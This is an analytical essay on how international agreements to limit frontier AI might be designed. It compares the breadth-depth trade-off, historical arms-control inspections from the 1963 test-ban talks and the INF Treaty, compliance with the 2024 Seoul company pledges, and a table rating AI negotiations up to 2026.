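The economist Scott Barrett predicted in 1994 that environmental agreements would be either broad but shallow or deep but narrow. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* says that climate negotiators have since confirmed this "with depressing regularity". A country that stays outside a treaty benefits from the members' pollution cuts without paying for them, and it has more reason to stay out as membership becomes more expensive.

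Negotiators can also reach unanimity by deleting any provision that a party opposes. Bernauer, in *On Commitment Levels and Compliance Mechanisms*, quotes Downs and colleagues' example of the Mediterranean Plan, an environmental agreement whose negotiators reached consensus by removing any meaningful restrictions.

A hypothetical example shows how designing a treaty to attract every state can reduce the total change it produces. Ten states each have a different limit on the depth ofe treaty they would accept, meaning how demanding it is, from 1 for the most reluctant to 10 for the keenest. A treaty of depth 1 attracts all ten and produces 10 units of change in total. At depth 5, only six states join, but the total is 30. At depth 10, only one state joins, and the total is 10 again.

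The trade-off depends on every state having to accept the same level of commitment. Gilligan's *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (2004) shows that for many problems it disappears when members can set their policies at different levels. If each of the ten states accepts its own maximum, all ten join and the total is 55. But states may choose much less than their maximum. The Council of Europe's treaty lets states choose how to deal with companies, which allowed Ukraine to promise "other appropriate measures" without naming any.

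In a paper on consensus treaties, Barrett shows that countries will often do better with a modest treaty that everyone joins than with a stricter one that some refuse. Barrett (2000) argues that negotiators will rarely secure an ideal treaty but could often do better than they have, and that they fall short partly because they misunderstand the task.

For frontier AI, a treaty's value depends largely on whether the reluctant states are the ones with frontier developers. If they are the two states in the example that would accept only depths of 1 and 2, the treaty of depth 5 has six members but restrains no frontier model. A shallow agreement that includes both states may then be worth more than its total suggests.

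Shallow agreements might also deepen later. In *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, Chacha and Nussipov argue that large groups of states trade depth for breadth in their initial agreements, when their preferences differ most. They expect no such trade-off in follow-up agreements. The first two AI summits fit this pattern. Seoul kept Bletchley's invitation list, and its ministers went further by planning shared risk thresholds. But France and India brought in many more countries and chose new themes, so their declarations were more like initial agreements than follow-ups.

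### What coded negotiations show

Treaty theory explains which deals are likely to last, but offers much less guidance on how negotiators should behave. The most direct evidence on this comes from *Problem-solving and Bargaining in International Negotiations* (Wagner, 2008), which compares thirteen negotiations involving the United States. They include a trade agreement with Turkey in the late 1930s, the division of river water with Mexico, rights to an airfield in Saudi Arabia, the treaty that restored Austria's independence, and the Fourth World Conference on Women.

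For most of the cases, Wagner used declassified reports that American negotiators had sent home about their conversations. She classified each statement as bargaining or problem-solving, and each article of the resulting agreement as integrative (serving both sides' aims), a compromise or lopsided. For each case, she could then compare the percentages of each type of statement with the percentages of each type of article.

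In *Procedural Justice, Problem Solving, and Negotiation Outcomes* (Wagner and Druckman, 2010), a second coder who did not know the purpose of the study checked randomly chosen meetings and a tenth of the articles. The two coders agreed on 73% of the statements and 91% of the articles. They had records of the talks themselves, so classifying AI diplomacy from press conferences may be less reliable.

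In eleven of the cases, problem-solving was associated with integrative outcomes and with fair procedure, meaning that the talks were open, the parties were fairly represented and treated, and they agreed voluntarily. Bargaining was associated with compromises and lopsided terms. Wagner and Druckman also counted how many years each agreement stayed in force without a violation. Problem-solving was linked to longer-lasting agreements, and fair procedure seemed to explain the link.

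This supports problem-solving, but it doesn't show that it caused the better results. Negotiators may explore each other's needs because the subject already has a solution that suits both sides. Friendly governments may be both more open in talks and more likely to keep agreements. The data also can't establish which factor comes first. In 2010, Wagner and Druckman found modest support for the idea that problem-solving leads to fair procedure, which leads to integrative outcomes. In *The role of justice in historical negotiations* (2012), again with eleven historical cases, they proposed that fair procedure leads to problem-solving, which leads to integrative outcomes. They call the later results heuristic and recommend larger and more varied samples.

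The sample is also a poor match for AI. The cases were not chosen at random, although Wagner and Druckman say they rejected none for contradicting the hypothesis. Most of the talks were between the United States and allies or weaker states, and the reports give the American side's view of what the others said. The comparison includes only talks that produced an agreement, because it relies on coding the agreement's articles, so it can't show whether problem-solving makes a deal more likely.

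Irmer and Druckman (2009), in *Explaining negotiation outcomes*, tried more seriously to find a cause. They coded 26 violent conflicts that ended in settlements after the Second World War, and found that process and outcome remained strongly related after they controlled for four features of the context. They then followed four cases phase by phase and concluded that the process did affect the outcome, probably by building trust. But these too were all settled conflicts, so a study of talks that failed despite patient problem-solving would be useful.

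### Three inspections or seven

The nuclear test ban talks of 1962 and 1963 failed to produce a ban on all tests, although Washington and Moscow both said they wanted one. Other countries could detect an explosion in the atmosphere from its radioactive debris, but an underground one could look like an earthquake on a seismograph. The United States therefore wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites, but the Soviet Union regarded inspection as a cover for spying.

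In 1960 the Americans wanted about 20 inspections a year, and the Soviets offered three but later withdrew the offer. In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, Nikita Khrushchev wrote to President Kennedy and again offered two or three. He believed an American negotiator had said this would be enough. Kennedy replied that there had been a misunderstanding and that the American figure was eight to ten. By February 1963 the Americans had come down to seven, but the Soviets stayed at three. Khrushchev told Norman Cousins, an American editor, that he had persuaded his colleagues to accept three and that the Americans had then made him look foolish.

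In *Getting to Yes*, Fisher and Ury use these talks to warn against arguing over positions. They complain that the two sides fought over the number of inspections without settling whether an "inspection" meant one person looking around for a day or a hundred people prying for a month. This criticism is a little unfair to the Americans, who wanted to discuss procedures while the Soviet side insisted on settling the number first.

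The number of inspections mattered less than it seemed, because better instruments could make each inspection more likely to find a test. Suppose a country has 40 unexplained tremors a year, one of them a secret test, and inspectors pick sites at random. Seven inspections have a 17.5% chance of finding the test, and three have a 7.5% chance. If better instruments rule out all but ten of the tremors, three inspections have a 30% chance. Seismology research had already helped the Americans lower their demand. More of it might have closed the gap between the two sides, although Kennedy also had to worry about senators who thought even seven inspections were too few.

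Khrushchev instead proposed a partial ban that July, which Western governments had suggested earlier. Negotiators finished it in under two weeks, and the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed it on 5 August 1963. The treaty needed no inspections because it allowed underground tests and banned only those in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each state could monitor from outside the others' territory.

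On the four measures, the partial ban did well on agreement and compliance. More than 100 states joined, but France and China did not, and both kept testing in the atmosphere for years. Its depth was mixed. It stopped the three original signatories from adding to radioactive fallout, but the two superpowers then carried out more than a thousand tests underground. Governments didn't finish a treaty banning all tests until 1996, and it has never entered into force.

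Outsiders can see some AI activities without entering a building, such as the public release of a model or the construction of a huge data centre. These are like nuclear tests in the atmosphere. A training run inside an existing data centre is more like an underground test, because it is harder to detect from outside. If negotiators drop inspection to save a deal, they will probably get commitments that cover only the activities outsiders can see.

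### The inspections Moscow accepted in 1987

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 abolished American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them, 1,846 Soviet and 846 American. Moscow accepted far more inspection than it had refused in 1963:

| | Test-ban talks, 1963 | INF Treaty, 1987 |
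|---|---|---|
| Short-notice inspections | Moscow offered 3 a year and Washington wanted 7 | 20 a year for three years, then 15 a year for five, then 10 a year for five |
| Permanent presence | Unmanned seismic stations | Up to 30 inspectors living at one missile plant in each country |
| Result | No complete ban | Inspections until 2001 |

The short-notice inspections total 185 for each side over thirteen years, not counting inspections to check the original missile lists or observe the missiles' destruction.

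Mikhail Gorbachev wanted to reduce military spending and thought Soviet secrecy was making other countries more afraid. In September 1986, at a conference in Stockholm on military exercises, his government agreed to accept up to three inspections a year on its own territory, with no right of refusal. This small commitment on troop movements meant that the principle of on-site inspection was no longer in dispute when the missile talks reached their final stage.

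The deal had also become easier to check. Earlier proposals would have let the Soviet Union keep some missiles in Asia, so inspectors would have had to count them and watch for hidden extras. In July 1987 Gorbachev agreed to eliminate the missiles everywhere. Once the deadline for destroying them had passed, finding a single missile of the banned type would prove a violation.

The inspections were also reciprocal. Washington had asked for the right to inspect almost anywhere at short notice. Once Moscow seemed willing to agree, American officials considered the prospect of Soviet inspectors in their own factories and intelligence sites, and reduced the demand. The treaty limited short-notice visits to listed places. A government that demands intrusive inspection of a rival's AI laboratories should expect to have to consider whether it would accept the same inspections of its own.

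Both strategies deserve some credit. President Reagan had proposed abolishing these missiles in 1981 and deployed new ones in Europe when Moscow refused, which suggests that firmness worked. But the Soviet delegation walked out in 1983, and agreement came only after Gorbachev narrowed the scope of the deal by no longer making it depend on limits to American missile defence. The treaty also relied on detailed joint work on what inspectors could see.

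Downs and colleagues class the INF Treaty as deeper than SALT but doubt that it shows how deep an agreement rivals will accept. The Soviet political system was changing so fast that a comparison with earlier Soviet behaviour exaggerates what the treaty achieved. The commitment held for about two decades. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned missile, which Russia denied, and in 2019 the United States withdrew from the treaty. Russia developed the disputed missile after inspections had ended, so continuing them might have prevented or settled the dispute.

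### Compliance with the Seoul pledges

The pledges companies made in Seoul are the best test of compliance with AI commitments, because they included a promise anyone could check. Each company was to publish a framework for managing severe risks by the Paris summit in February 2025. Sixteen companies signed in May 2024, and four joined later.

In 2025, METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, counted twelve of the twenty signatories with such a framework, including ten of the original sixteen. Most of the frameworks appeared in the weeks around the deadline, though xAI had only a draft ready. None of the three Chinese signatories (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI) was among the twelve, so the arrangement that brought Chinese firms in did not lead them to produce frameworks. Counts can differ by a company or so, depending on which documents qualify.

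All twelve frameworks scored poorly when SaferAI, a French organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, graded them against 65 criteria in late 2025, using standards from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so companies could have improved considerably by copying each other.

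The count also overstates how much the pledge changed. Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks in 2023, and Google DeepMind published one days before the summit, so the pledge to publish required nothing new of these three leading developers. It may have changed more at companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, although they also faced pressure from customers and possible regulation.

Promises about conduct are harder to check than promises to publish. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul pledge by releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without promptly publishing details of its safety tests. Google said it was keeping its commitments, and nobody had the authority to decide who was right.

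The hardest promise in the Seoul pledge was to stop developing or deploying a model if its risks stayed too high. OpenAI wrote in its April 2025 framework that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. That is understandable for a company in a race, but it makes its restraint depend on competitors when restraint is hardest. Anthropic withheld Mythos from public release in 2026, but the Seoul pledge may not have influenced that decision, since a company can have many other reasons to keep such a tool from hackers.

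California's 2025 law now requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and the EU's code of practice has a similar provision. A framework published under these rules is therefore poor evidence that a company is keeping a voluntary promise. But the pledge helped create a practice that legislators could then make mandatory. Advocates of small first steps hope for this progression, while American critics of vague promises fear it.

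### Whether fear makes sovereignty matter less

A commitment also has to hold if its members reconsider it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines how states might end an agreement that caps training compute. Finke assumes that NATO's members and China sign, that no member can switch off another's computers, and that reputation is the main reason to comply.

Such a treaty needs conditions for raising the cap. Finke judges possible conditions by how accurately they show that the danger has fallen, how much sovereignty they preserve, how easily the parties can tell when they are met, and whether earlier treaties offer a precedent. He ranks accuracy first and sovereignty second. A fixed time limit is simple to check but inaccurate, since it can expire before AI is any safer. Progress in safety research is a more accurate condition, but experts may disagree about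 whether there has been enough.

He recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. If members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the deal by two years or let it end. A state could leave on four months' notice after extraordinary events, such as a country outside the treaty acquiring enough chips to catch up. The notice period is short because companies can now build a large data centre quickly, the fastest so far in about four months.

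The ranking depends on Finke's expectation that sovereignty will matter less to governments that believe strongly in the danger. He compares them with governments that feared nuclear war in the 1960s. Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the Cuban crisis would lead to nuclear war at one in three or higher, and states later accepted international inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968.

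The test-ban talks are a hard case for this view. They peaked within months of the Cuban missile crisis, under the two leaders who had been through it. Fear may well have moved Khrushchev from accepting no inspections back to accepting three, but it did not move him to the seven the United States wanted, and the dispute over sovereignty prevented a complete ban. The missile talks don't fit either, because they collapsed in 1983, when fear of war was high, and succeeded in 1987, when relations were much warmer.

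The NPT is also weaker evidence than it seems that powerful states will accept inspections. Its compulsory inspections apply only to states without nuclear weapons, so the United States and the Soviet Union did not have to open their own weapons programmes. They accepted limits on other countries' secrecy, whereas an AI treaty would require the leading powers to open their own laboratories.

Governments have insisted on the right to withdraw even from treaties on weapons they feared. Nearly all the nuclear and biological weapons treaties in Finke's survey let a state leave if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. North Korea used such a clause to leave the NPT in 2003, though many states don't recognise its departure, and the United States used one to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002.

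A simple calculation shows when fear should help. Let an agreement remove a share $r$ of the expected harm $H$ from AI, at a sovereignty cost of $S$. Let $c$ be the chance that a rival cheats without detection, and $V$ the loss if it does. A government gains by signing when

$$rH > S + cV.$$

With invented values of $r = 0.1$, $H = 100$, $S = 4$, $c = 0.1$ and $V = 50$, the benefit is 10 and the cost is 9, so the government signs. If the government comes to think AI is twice as powerful, it will probably double both $H$ and $V$, because a more dangerous technology is also a more valuable one to lead in. The benefit is then 20 and the cost is 14. The sovereignty cost $S$ stays at 4, so it matters proportionally less, as Finke expects.

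But if cheating is easier and $c$ is 0.3, the loss starts at 19, so the government refuses. Doubling $H$ and $V$ raises the benefit to 20 and the loss to 34, which gives the government even more reason to refuse. Fear therefore helps an agreement only when the parties can catch cheats, or when they fear an accident rather than a rival's victory.

Finke partly protects his assumption by considering only states already willing to negotiate a limit. His evidence that they would share a strong belief in the danger is a statement signed by leading AI figures in the United States and China, not by governments. The alarm over Mythos is better evidence of how governments respond. It led to a dialogue and a promised incident channel, but no inspections or cap.

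### The AI record on the four measures

The table rates the main AI negotiations on the four measures, using the earlier interpretations of each side's strategy. It includes common limits on frontier models, even though there is no agreement on them, because listing only signed texts would leave out the failures. The depth ratings are based on judgements about what governments or companies would have done without the commitments.

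No row shows both leading powers taking part in a commitment with much depth. The incident channel could come closest if it starts to work. Crediting a strategy with a result is also risky, because governments probably chose narrow terms for the same reasons they couldn't get deep ones.

| Negotiation | Main strategy | Agreement | Participation | Depth | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Problem-solving by the host | Yes | 28 countries and the EU, with the US and China | Very low | Too vague to test |
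| Seoul ministerial statement, 2024 | Unclear | Yes | 27 countries and the EU, without China | Low, but with a plan for shared risk thresholds | Poor, as the Paris text left the thresholds out |
| Seoul company pledges, 2024 | Problem-solving, by moving the promise to companies | Yes | 20 companies, three of them Chinese | Low for the leaders, higher for some followers | 12 of 20 published a framework in 2025 |
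| US-China nuclear statement, 2024 | Narrow subject on which both already agreed | Yes | Both leading powers | Very low | Neither side can check |
| Council of Europe treaty, 2024 | Firm demands, then flexible wording | Signed but not in force | 21 signatories, one ratification | Low for the EU, uncertain elsewhere | Not yet testable |
| Paris statement, 2025 | Firm refusal by the US | Yes, without the US and Britain | About 60 signatories, with China | Low | Good on the promised UN bodies |
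| UN panel and dialogue, 2025–26 | Firm opposition by the US to the panel | Yes | Nearly all states can take part | Low | Both bodies are working |
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | Scope narrowing | Yes | 91 endorsers, with the US and China | Very low | Almost nothing to break |
| Call by Norway, Finland and others, 2026 | Coalition-building | A joint appeal | More than 30 leaders, without the US or China at its launch | None so far | No duties to keep |
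| US-China incident channel, 2026 | Problem-solving, with chips kept apart | In principle | Both leading powers | Moderate if it works | Not working by mid-November |
| Common limits on frontier models | Firm positions on both sides | No | None | None | None |
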